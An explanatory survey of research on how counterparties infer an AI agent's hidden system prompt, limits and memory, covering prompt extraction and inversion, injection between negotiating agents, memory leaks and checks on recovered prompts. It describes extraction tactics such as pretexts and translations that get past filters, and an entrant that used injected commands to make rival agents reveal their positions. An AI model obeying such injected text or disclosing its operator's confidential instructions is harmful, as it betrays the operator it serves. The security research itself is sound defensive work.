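# Inferring an AI agent's hidden instructions and configuration during an interaction

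## What a deployed AI agent keeps hidden from its counterparty

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools in a loop, reading each result before it takes the next step. Companies and individuals now use agents to deal with others on their behalf. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, list products that negotiate bills by phone, call small businesses to ask for prices and run outbound sales. The operator, who sets up the agent, gives it instructions and limits that the counterparty it deals with does not normally see. Researchers in computer security, economics and machine learning have begun to measure how much of this a counterparty can infer during the interaction, and how much that helps it predict what the agent will do.

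Suppose a buying agent wants a refurbished laptop that a selling agent has listed at $480. The shop has told the selling agent to accept nothing below $400, to keep a friendly tone, and to give refunds only as store credit. The buying agent sees the listing and the messages but not these instructions. If it knew them, it would have little reason to pay $450, and it would bring up refunds before paying. The $400 is the seller's reservation value, the worst price a negotiator will accept. Li and Shi test agents on a very similar case, a used-car sale in which the briefing gives an asking price of $15,000, a minimum of $12,000 and an order to keep the minimum secret.

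### The parts of a configuration

The selling agent starts from a base model, which here means the trained language model before the operator adds anything. (Engineers also use the term for a model that has not yet had its chat training.) Many operators can rent the same base model, and whatever each one adds is its configuration.

The best-known part of an agent's hidden configuration is the system prompt, text that the operator places before the conversation to set the agent's role, goals and limits. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, compare it to the program logic of ordinary software, with the model as the general-purpose engine that executes it. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, classified the text of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them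 leaked or reconstructed, and found that about 58% of the words concerned tools and protocols and about 5% concerned safety policy. These shares are rough, since the automatic classifier got only 35 of 48 checked passages right, but the gap between them is wide. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it cut over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

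Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as a stock check or a refund. They limit what it can do, so a selling agent with no refund tool cannot issue a refund. Memory consists of notes the agent saves outside the conversation and reads back later. Retrieved documents are files it fetches when it needs them, such as the shop's returns policy. How much of the past an agent can see is also a setting. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) shows each player a fixed number of past rounds of a repeated game, and the paper reports that a longer history weakens the agents' intent to cooperate.

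Private values are the facts and numbers specific to one deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, draws a new reservation price for buyer and seller in every trial, so that the secret changes while the rest of the set-up can stay the same. Li and Shi put such values in the text of the briefing, where an agent can reveal them. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, instead models agents with machine-enforced discount limits and spending caps. If the operator keeps a cap in separate software rather than in the prompt, the agent has no text to leak, though it will still reject every offer beyond the cap.

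Sampling settings control the last step, in which software picks the next piece of text using the probabilities the language model has assigned to each possible piece. A low "temperature" makes the software pick the most likely piece almost every time, while a higher one makes it pick less likely pieces more often. This setting takes effect after the model has processed its input text and need not appear in that text.

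Before each reply, software joins the written parts into one long text. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists these parts as system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, the software converts the messages into a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with special markers to show who is speaking, and the model continues the sequence. Sometimes the software simply pastes the parts together. In the experiments in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the system prompt combines a description of the setting, a block for the experimental condition, the payoffs of a game and a common ending. Six settings, four games and two conditions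 give 48 different prompts. In the laptop sale, the shop's instructions would come first, then the tool descriptions and the returns policy, and the buyer's latest message would be a short passage near the end.

The text also changes from turn to turn. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that load files only when a task calls for them and replace long conversations with summaries. Limits can change too. In 30% of the situations in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, the person represented tightens the reservation value at the third turn. A counterparty that had already learned the old limit would then be relying on an outdated number.

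### Why two agents on one base model act differently

An agent takes action a with probability P(a | m, c, h), where m is its base model, c is its configuration and h is the history of the exchange that both sides can see. An action can be a message, a price, an acceptance or a tool call. The configuration includes anything the agent has written or read that the other side can't see, such as private notes.

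*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a simulated negotiator built on the same pattern. In each round, the negotiator draws its decision and price from a probability distribution that depends on the history and on its type, the game theory term for a player's private information. The type has only three components: a reservation value, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A real configuration may run to thousands of words, and the type covers only the small part that affects the bargain.

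The same model can produce very different behavior under different instructions. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked several models to write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Each model wrote 25 strategies under each of three instructions: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. Against cooperative opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated at a rate of 0.991 and its aggressive ones at 0.297. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the rates were 1.000 and 0.025. These strategies ran as fixed computer programs, and a model that chooses afresh each round may follow its instructions less consistently.

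An agent's prompt also affects its results in live negotiations. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations with every agent on GPT-4o-mini at the same low temperature. Agents with warmer prompts closed more deals, and those with more dominant prompts claimed more value in the deals they closed.

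Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a weaker effect of prompts. Its agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees under system prompts based on a short interview with each person. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for asking price, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. The base model did have a significant effect, with the same item selling for $2.68 more when the seller's agent was the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 rather than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The part of the configuration that mattered was therefore the asking price, and apparently not the bargaining style. The competition entrants had spent days tuning entire strategies, which may be why their prompts had a clearer effect than a line or two about style.

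Knowing the base model is therefore worth something by itself. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models. But a buying agent that knows m and h, and even has its own copy of the model to experiment on, still does not know which instructions the copy should run under. The best it can do is average over the configurations that might lie behind the messages so far:

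P(a | m, h) = Σ P(c | m, h) × P(a | m, c, h), summed over every possible c.

Suppose a buyer offers $380 for the laptop and thinks the agent's floor is equally likely to be $350 or $400. An agent with the lower floor would accept with probability 0.8, and one with the higher floor would never accept. The buyer's forecast is then 0.4, although the true probability is either 0.8 or 0. To forecast better, the buyer needs a sharper posterior, P(c | m, h), which is the probability of a configuration given the evidence so far. Bayes' rule determines how each new message should change it. Even a buyer who knew c completely could not always predict the agent's action, because the model's output is partly random.

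### Three routes to the hidden part

A counterparty can learn about c from what the agent states about itself, from the ordinary text it produces, or from its moves.

In system-prompt extraction, the counterparty gets the agent to state its hidden instructions, word for word or in substance. This requires only black-box access, the ability to send messages and read the replies. The extraction system in *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has only a chat connection to its target and cannot see the model's weights or probabilities. Extraction can recover the actual wording of the instructions, which neither of the other routes can do reliably. However, it can recover only what is in the text, so it cannot reveal a temperature setting or a cap in separate software. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) adds that some system prompts are closer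 to programs, with branching logic and formal tool descriptions, and finds that extraction does worse as prompts grow longer and more structured. An agent's statements can also reveal hidden information by accident. In one of Li and Shi's examples, the agent remarks that the seller seems motivated, a fact its briefing told it to withhold.

Prompt inversion estimates an agent's prompt from its ordinary output, without the agent ever discussing its instructions. The counterparty usually does this with a second model trained for the purpose. Some methods need only the text, while others need the probabilities the agent's model assigns to each possible next token, which some interfaces partly reveal. The result is usually the gist of the prompt, in the form of one that would produce similar output but may be worded quite differently. For the laptop seller, a run of cheerful messages that keep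 mentioning store credit would give a fair idea of the tone and the refund rule. The messages would reveal little about the $400, since that number may not affect the text until the price comes near it.

An agent's offers, concessions, refusals and delays all depend on its limits, whatever its text says, so a counterparty can use them to infer those limits. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an agent that negotiates a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. A cryptographic proof keeps the insurer from reading the figure, but the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The steps shrink from $250 to $100. If they kept shrinking in that proportion, the offers would level off at about $3,017, very near the true budget. This inference requires several rounds and some idea of how such agents concede, which the observer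 in Rani's study learns by training on records of earlier negotiations. It can reveal an agent's limit or goal, but not the wording of its instructions.

### Extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaking

Writers on AI security often mention prompt injection, jailbreaking and extraction together, but Nayan and colleagues separate them by objective. Prompt injection tries to override the application's instructions, jailbreaking tries to get past a model's behavioral or safety restrictions, and extraction tries to learn the hidden instructions. Success at one does not establish success at another. A buyer who gets the laptop for $200 by sending text that the selling agent mistakes for an order from the shop has used injection. A buyer who talks the agent into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it. After a pure extraction, the buyer knows about the $400, but the agent's rules are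 all still in force.

Injected commands can also extract hidden information for use in bargaining. An entrant in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues used them to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed those agents whenever they proposed anything worse. That entrant claimed more value than any other in the competition, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. Inferring an agent's instructions from its ordinary text or moves requires no injected commands, because an agent can reveal its instructions while following them perfectly.

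### Who wants the information

A competitor could rebuild an application from its leaked prompt. Every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues confirmed contained task rules that would allow this, and 1.6% contained access secrets such as the keys to paid services. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system prompt can also show attackers when a model relaxes its safety rules, and so what a jailbreak has to imitate. A negotiator could gain money by learning the other side's instructions, up to $80 in the laptop sale.

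Honest parties can also benefit from proof of how an agent is configured. In Xie's model, a buyer and a seller who apply the same fairness rule can fail to trade because they disagree about what the product is worth. Proof that the seller's agent follows a restrained pricing rule can make the trade possible, provided it covers the point in dispute. Users may not notice that their agent's set-up is costing them money. Participants in *Project Deal* rated the weaker model's deals about as fair as the stronger model's (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale), although the weaker model got them worse prices.

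Auditors cannot rely on what companies publish. Patsakis and colleagues compared five system prompts that Anthropic had released with leaked versions for the same models. The official texts averaged 3,080 words, about a third of them on safety policy. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 9% on safety and 57% on tools and protocols. Nobody outside the company can fully verify the leaked files, but four of the five contained between 76% and 94% of the official text. This suggests that the published prompts were accurate but omitted most of the operating instructions.

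## How agents come to disclose their hidden instructions

The agent selling the laptop can turn down $390 only if its model reads the line that sets the minimum price at $400. The model receives that line in the same text as the buyer's messages. A model that can use the line to judge an offer can also repeat it in a reply, and a counterparty attempting extraction tries to find a message that makes it do so.

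### Why a model can repeat the instructions it follows

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing on all the text so far and giving some earlier tokens more weight than others, a process called attention. Repeating a passage is one of the simpler uses of attention, since the model only has to attend to each word in turn. The model has no mechanism that lets it read a passage but prevents it from repeating the passage. Many operators therefore add a sentence telling the model to keep its instructions secret, but this sentence is also part of the text the model draws on.

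Training chat models to do what users ask makes it harder for them to keep their instructions secret. Users often have good reason to ask a model to repeat or summarize earlier text, such as a contract they pasted in or the conversation so far. A model told to keep its instructions secret has to make an exception for any request that would reveal them, and it has to recognize those requests even when they never mention the instructions.

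The problem became widely known in February 2023, when users of Microsoft's new Bing Chat posted what they said were its hidden instructions. Outsiders could rarely check such finds against the true text. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) therefore ran experiments with prompts they already knew. They tested 853 hidden prompts on 11 language models, sent each model a set of short requests, and used a program to pick the reply most likely to contain the prompt. They counted a prompt as recovered if the chosen reply contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. They recovered 68% of the prompts from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, and 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B, the least resistant. They recovered 86% from GPT-4, where recovering one prompt cost less than a dollar.

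Some of these models receive special markers that separate the operator's text from the user's, which would let them treat the two differently, but the markers made little difference. The models with markers disclosed between 86% and 95% of their prompts, and the Vicuna models, which have none, disclosed between 83.5% and 94.5%. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether more capable models leak more, as one would expect if disclosure is a form of obedience. They found a weak correlation (0.28) between a model's score on a general knowledge test and the share of its prompts that they recovered. This is weak evidence because they tested only 11 models, and GPT-4 leaked slightly less than the less capable GPT-3.5.

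The prompts in these experiments were short and mostly ordinary task descriptions, so the rates are a poor guide to long prompts that an operator has tried to protect. However, Zhang and colleagues also obtained what appeared to be the system prompts of Bard, Bing Chat, Claude and ChatGPT. For Claude 3, they could compare the result with a version that was already public.

A recovered prompt can also help identify the base model. Zhang and colleagues ran each recovered prompt on six candidate models and chose the model whose output most resembled the service's. They chose correctly for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. A buyer who identified the laptop seller's model this way would know both m and part of c.

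The simplest published extraction methods ask for the hidden instructions outright or give a pretext for wanting them. Others include the request in a legitimate task, or ask for the text in an altered form, such as a translation, to get past a filter that searches for the original English wording. Researchers have also used automated search to find strings of text that make an open model disclose its prompt, then tried the same strings on commercial services. The *Just Ask* system uses an AI agent to search for effective requests.

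### How many deployed applications leak

Laboratory prompts may be easier to recover than those of real products. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. On GPT Store and Poe, an application is mostly a system prompt. The other four platforms also let developers add tools and workflows.

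An automated program with only an ordinary user's access then sent each application extraction requests that people had already shared in open security communities. It sent every request ten times because a model's replies vary. The true prompts were secret, so the team asked developers to confirm the leaks where it could reach them. Otherwise, it counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in content and two researchers, reading the logs separately, judged it real. A model that invented the same false prompt every time could pass this second test, so the published rates may be somewhat high.

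Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, or 88.7%. The rates on the six platforms were 81.0%, 85.0%, 89.0%, 90.5%, 93.0% and 93.5%, but they withheld which rate belongs to which platform. Publicly available requests still worked on most of these applications three years after the first controlled experiments.

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Measuring exactly how much such an instruction helps would require the same figure for the applications that did not leak, but the counts do set a limit. Even if all 136 applications that did not leak had one, about 550 of the roughly 690 applications with a secrecy instruction, or 80%, would still have leaked.

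Every leaked prompt contained task rules, and 5.1% also revealed how the application's workflows ran, including their names and the inputs the tools took. Another 4.7% exposed material from private documents, and 2.9% revealed personal details of the developer, in some cases a home address. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the key to a paid mapping service in the prompt. In 0.8% of cases, mainly on one platform, the prompt included the platform's rules for resisting jailbreaks and injection. An attacker can learn from these rules what to avoid.

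All six platforms acknowledged the findings. Alibaba and Baidu classified them as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties, while the other four assigned no formal severity. OpenAI says in its public policy that model safety problems do not fit well in a bug bounty program, because engineers cannot fix them one by one. Yang and colleagues also wrote to 368 developers. Many who replied were surprised that users could get at the prompt. Some removed personal information, and the travel planner's developer cancelled the exposed key.

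### Why secrecy instructions fail

To find out why a model disregards an instruction it has plainly received, Yang and colleagues examined three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. For each model they combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy instructions and 200 extraction requests, which made 200,000 cases. They then measured how the model divided its attention between the secrecy instruction and the request:

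defense attention ratio = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(request)),

where A is the average attention that the reply's tokens give to each token of the passage in brackets. A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention. Where the model disclosed its prompt, the ratio tended to be low, and where it refused, the ratio tended to be higher. The difference was already present at the first token of the reply. That matters because every later token builds on what the model has already written, and a reply that starts by complying usually goes on complying. Yang and colleagues call this shift of attention away from the secrecy instruction "attention drift".

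They traced the imbalance through four stages of the calculation. The model first turns every token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, which represents the token in context. At this stage, the secrecy instruction and the request produce values of similar size. The model then computes a second list, the key, from each hidden state. Later tokens use these keys to find relevant text, and the request's keys have a very slight advantage.

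The gap opens at the third stage. For the token it is about to write, the model computes a query, q, and compares it with the key, k, of each earlier token:

score = q · k / √d,

where d is the length of the key. The score is high when query and key point in the same direction. The query reflects the answer that the model is composing, and an answer usually has more to do with the user's latest message than with a general rule about secrecy. The request's tokens therefore tend to score higher. Yang and colleagues see this as a normal feature of attention, which helps a model stay on the subject.

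A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so a token that scores two points more than another gets about 7.4 times the attention. Most tokens have negative scores and receive very little, so a few high-scoring tokens get most of the attention. In Mistral-7B, during successful extractions, 8.7% of the request's tokens scored zero or more, compared with 5.8% of the secrecy instruction's. Among the tokens that scored zero or more, the request's also had a slightly higher average score (0.62 compared with 0.52).

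In Llama-2-7B the two groups were closer, at 1.5% and 1.4%, with average scores of 0.34 and 0.24. Averages like these would give the request only about a fifth more attention per token. Most of the final gap presumably comes from a few tokens with scores far above average.

Attention drift correlates with disclosure but may not cause it, since a model about to comply for some other reason would also attend closely to the request. AREA, a defense that Yang and colleagues built to hold attention on the secrecy instruction, reduces leaks, but its training also rewards refusal directly, so the reduction may not come from the change in attention. The measurements also come from small models, and the commercial applications in the survey may run on much larger ones that fail for different reasons.

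### Leaks from the rest of the configuration

Operators also give agents instructions outside the system prompt, and these can leak without anyone questioning the agent. In October 2026 Dan Saltman, the founder of Redact, found hidden notes to an AI in WhatsApp's public help pages. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, Saltman (2026) reports that he read all 545 pages linked from the help center and found 102 notes on 80 of them. The notes didn't appear on screen but were in the data the site sent to the browser. Redact sells tools for deleting social media content, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But archived copies of the pages let others check the text, and journalists at *WIRED* did so, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026).

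Most of the notes were harmless, such as a reminder that refunds go through the app store. Two were more awkward for the company. One covered people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. It instructed the AI to explain that the account would eventually expire, and not to recommend contacting a data protection regulator, although WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe says users may complain to one. The other applied once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, and instructed the AI not to cite privacy law even if the user brought it up.

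WhatsApp, which Meta owns, removed all the notes between October 15 and October 18. It told *WIRED* that they were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them on the public pages. A spokesperson said the company wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". Saltman's find shows what instructions WhatsApp gave the chatbot, but a user would still have to test the chatbot to learn how closely it followed them. Unlike in the cases in the survey, the model played no part in the leak and could not have prevented it.

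An agent can also keep its system prompt secret while disclosing much of the internal data around it. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test that the security company Quarkslab ran on a customer's support assistant before its release. The testers made more than 200 attempts and never obtained the system prompt. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant, in various ways, to reveal something about itself, and all failed. The testers then switched to requests that dictated the format of the answer and asked nothing about the assistant. It began disclosing internal data on attempt 131.

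These requests eventually yielded the names of the assistant's component agents, its tool calls with the values passed to each tool, its safety classifier's verdicts, and internal procedures written for support staff. El Yadini attributes the leak to a rule in the system prompt that led the assistant to judge the question and ignore the content of its answer. The assistant answered a question about an insurance claim because it looked innocent, and the software passed on whatever the model wrote. To protect confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a replica built around a fictional health insurer and running on GPT-4.1 mini. The replica shows how the leak works, but not how often the same approach would succeed elsewhere.

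A negotiator may learn more from an agent's tool calls than from its prompt. Suppose the laptop shop keeps its $400 price floor out of the prompt, and the agent checks each offer by calling a pricing tool. If the tool's output includes the floor, that figure enters the model's context, and the agent could disclose it by leaking the output.

An agent's memory can leak in much the same way. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested a health-records agent and a shopping agent, both running on GPT-4o and each with 200 earlier user requests in memory. When a new message arrives, such an agent looks up the three or four most similar past requests and adds them to the model's prompt as examples. With 30 messages, the team recovered 50 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. These were nearly all the requests that the agents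 had looked up, which numbered 55 and 27. Agents that looked up more examples at a time, or had larger memories, generally leaked more. All users shared one memory in these tests. With that setup, a buyer might learn what earlier customers had said to the laptop seller. Wang and colleagues note that separating users' memories would limit the damage.

### When the counterparty is another agent

Most of these tests pitted a person or a testing program against a single assistant. Two negotiating agents exchange many messages, and each can gain from learning the other's secrets. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, an entry called "Inject+Voss" claimed the most value by combining injected commands with a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss, who answers a poor offer by asking how he is supposed to accept it. Vaccaro and colleagues do not separate the effects of the two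 techniques.

They also give no figure for how often the injected commands worked. Because all the agents shared one base model, a command that worked on one opponent had a good chance of working on the others. The entry did not win overall, because the ranking counted opponents' ratings alongside the value claimed.

The agent with the best combined results prepared a detailed private plan before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop opponents from reading it. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' ratings. Its preparation may explain most of these results, but its secrecy did not prevent it from making deals that the other side liked.

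Agents also give information away when nobody is attacking them. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 negotiations for groups of three to seven agents, which had up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. Each agent held some facts it could share and some that could hurt it if they came out. In one case, a commissioner needs a quick deal on renewable energy because a secret data center will raise demand for power. The commissioner's agent tells another party about "urgent pressures" and a large new project on the way. The other party now knows that the commissioner is in a hurry, even though the agent has not recited its instructions.

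Juneja and colleagues ran each model under two conditions. In the implicit condition, an agent had to work out from its role which facts were sensitive. In the explicit condition, its system prompt listed the facts it must not disclose and the penalties for doing so. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether the agent had disclosed each private fact in full, in part or not at all. The table gives the percentage of private facts disclosed.

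| Model | Implicit, full or partial | Explicit, full or partial | Explicit, full only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7 | 31.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5 | 32.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 50.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4 | 56.0 | 8.0 |

Telling an agent exactly what to withhold reduced disclosure by 4 to 10 percentage points. Most of the remaining disclosures were partial hints like the commissioner's. Rules can't easily prevent such hints, because an agent seeking a fast deal has to argue for one, and its arguments tend to reveal why it needs it. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 often disclosed much of their private information by the second or third round. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick withheld theirs for longer.

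The rates for partial disclosure may overstate what a real counterparty would learn. The judge received a pointed question about each secret, such as whether a chairman had a personal financial interest in a project. Someone who already knows what to ask will notice hints that a negotiator would miss. The scenarios also encourage openness, because Juneja and colleagues designed each one to be solvable if the agents knew one another's private facts.

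They found that models which disclosed more tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements, and they suggest a trade-off between privacy and completing the task. GPT-5 is a large exception, since it disclosed the least but generally had the highest task scores. Few negotiations ended in agreement, with or without explicit privacy instructions. GPT-4 reached agreement most often, with all parties accepting the same proposal in 13.5% of cases without those instructions and 9.2% with them.

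## Checking whether a recovered prompt is genuine

Suppose the laptop seller's agent, pressed for its instructions, produces a page that gives its minimum price as $430. The buyer cannot tell from the page alone whether it is genuine, and if the real minimum is $400, believing it could mean paying $30 more than necessary. A language model can write plausible instructions without a source to copy, so the agent may have made up the whole page, including the price. The text may also be an outdated version or a decoy that the shop planted. An agent with web search can even return another product's prompt. In July 2025 a user obtained what looked like the instructions of Grok 4 Heavy, an xAI chatbot. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the chatbot might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

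### Agreement between repeated answers

The easiest check is to ask again. A model that is copying from its instructions should produce the same content every time, while one that is making up an answer may not. When Yang and colleagues could not get a developer's confirmation, they relied on seven matching answers out of ten. Zheng and colleagues defined success as agreement between answers in *Just Ask*, a test of 41 commercial models that they ran in January 2026 and presented that year at the machine learning conference ICML.

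JustAsk is a coding agent with a fixed list of 28 conversational strategies, half of them single messages and half spread over several turns. After each attempt, it updates its record of what has worked on the current model, then picks a strategy that has done well or that it has rarely tried. It had 20 attempts per model and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Of the 41 models, 12 were closed, 23 had openly available weights, and six were community modifications of other models.

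Zheng and colleagues scored each model by comparing its answers with one another. Software turned every answer into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then computed the cosine similarity of two lists, a and b:

sim(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Self-consistency compares two answers to the same strategy, and cross-strategy consistency compares answers to different strategies. The consistency score is the average of the two, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.846 on self-consistency and 0.809 on cross-strategy consistency, for an average of 0.828.

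All 41 models passed, which gives the paper its headline success rate of 100%. That rate depends heavily on the cutoff of 0.7, which Zheng and colleagues picked after looking at the spread of scores across successful and failed attempts. The lowest-scoring model got 0.715. The number of models passing would have been 37 with a cutoff of 0.75, 30 with 0.80, and 19 with 0.85. The records for MiniMax M2.1 also conflict. Its log shows one attempt and no further validation, but the results list both kinds of score for it, and those need at least three answers.

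Vague answers agree easily. Zheng and colleagues class 68% of the recovered texts as weak, meaning that they give a basic identity and generic guidelines. Another 29% had specific rules and priorities, and only Grok's contained actual prompt text. In a worked example in the paper, two answers score 0.891 although they share little beyond a company name, a commitment to being helpful, safe and truthful, and a refusal to assist with harmful or illegal requests. Most chat models would probably give a similar answer, with or without hidden instructions.

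A model can also repeat the same false statement every time. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. When JustAsk questioned them again with other strategies, six never gave the right name, two were partly wrong, and three corrected themselves once it gave them details of the interface they were running on. Zheng and colleagues think these models learned the wrong names from training text generated by other companies' models. They still counted all 11 as successful extractions.

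StepFun's Step3 named three different developers (StepFun, DeepSeek and OpenAI) depending on the strategy, but its consistency score was still 0.77, presumably because a developer's name is only a few words of a long and otherwise similar answer. A minimum price is even shorter. Two versions of the laptop seller's prompt, one with $400 and one with $430, would have nearly the same embedding, so a high score would give the buyer almost no evidence about the minimum price, which is the figure that matters most.

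In tests where Zheng and colleagues knew the true prompt, the consistency score had a correlation of 0.94 with the similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt. This is good evidence that higher consistency goes with greater accuracy when a model has a prompt to disclose, but it does not cover models that have none.

### Whether there was a prompt to recover

A developer who uses a model through its API normally writes the system prompt and can leave it empty. Zheng and colleagues do not report that they or any operator gave the 41 models a system prompt for this test.

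Companies differ in what they send a model through such a bare interface. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, its updates to the Claude apps' prompt do not apply to the API. OpenAI seems to add at least a little text. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through the API. GPT-5 gave the correct date, which it could not have learned in training, and gave it again in French after Willison added a system prompt telling it to speak French. Some of the 41 models may therefore have received a short text from the vendor, or a longer one for a search product such as Perplexity's, and others may have received nothing.

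Claude Opus 4.5 at first described its identity and principles but denied having a document it could quote. Zheng and colleagues recorded this as a partial result. JustAsk continued until a five-turn conversation produced a fuller account, which they counted as a success. If nobody had given the model a prompt, its denial was correct. The wrong developer names also suggest that there was no developer prompt to recover, because such a prompt would normally include the right name.

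The 100% figure therefore shows that every model will give a fairly stable description of how it behaves if asked with some persistence. A model can produce such a description from its training alone. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement and not accuracy where no public text exists, but they write in their conference summary that JustAsk recovered the hidden instructions nearly every time. For a counterparty, a description from training is evidence about the base model, m, and not about the configuration, c. More than a quarter of the models named the wrong developer, so it is weak evidence even about m.

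### Comparison with a trusted copy

A developer who recognizes the recovered text can confirm that it is genuine, provided they are honest and wrote the whole prompt. But many developers have no reason to reply when asked, and a platform may add text that the developers using it never see.

Software that runs on the user's own computer can provide better evidence, because its files may contain the prompts. Zheng and colleagues first targeted Claude Code, whose main agent hands work to subagents with their own prompts. The main agent disclosed its instructions at once, but the subagents refused until the main agent changed its approach. Zheng and colleagues then compared the text from Explore, a read-only subagent, with a prompt that others had recovered by decompiling the published software package. The similarity was 0.94, and although the wording differed, both versions prohibited creating,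 modifying or deleting files.

The package exists independently of the model's answers, so this is much stronger evidence than agreement between answers. However, it covers a prompt of only about 440 tokens and not any text the software adds while it runs.

Open-source products allow the same comparison. With a budget of 15 attempts, JustAsk's text scored 0.872 against the prompt in the source code of Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 against the one in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Zheng and colleagues also gave four models a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, and scores after three attempts ranged from 0.727 to 0.812. On one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that made plain requests did slightly better than JustAsk after three attempts (0.801 against 0.756), but JustAsk was ahead by the fifth and reached 0.889 after ten. All these targets were known to have a prompt, so the scores are a better guide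 to what JustAsk can recover than the 100% figure.

Some companies publish their prompts. xAI posts Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the text JustAsk recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 with the official version. A match with a public document is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have seen the document in training. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts by July 2025, four months before it released Grok 4.1 Fast.

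A mismatch does not prove much either, since companies do not publish everything. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Published prompts can also be out of date. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts by Grok on a system prompt with a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the published history of the prompt, which xAI was updating by hand. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports three incidents that year in which X users received a modified Grok prompt.

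### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

A buyer with a candidate text can also check whether the agent behaves as if it had that text. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this, Prompt Detective, in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* They meant it for prompt owners who suspect that another service has copied their prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe the procedure and use it instead to notice when a company changes a chatbot's prompt to promote a religious or political view.

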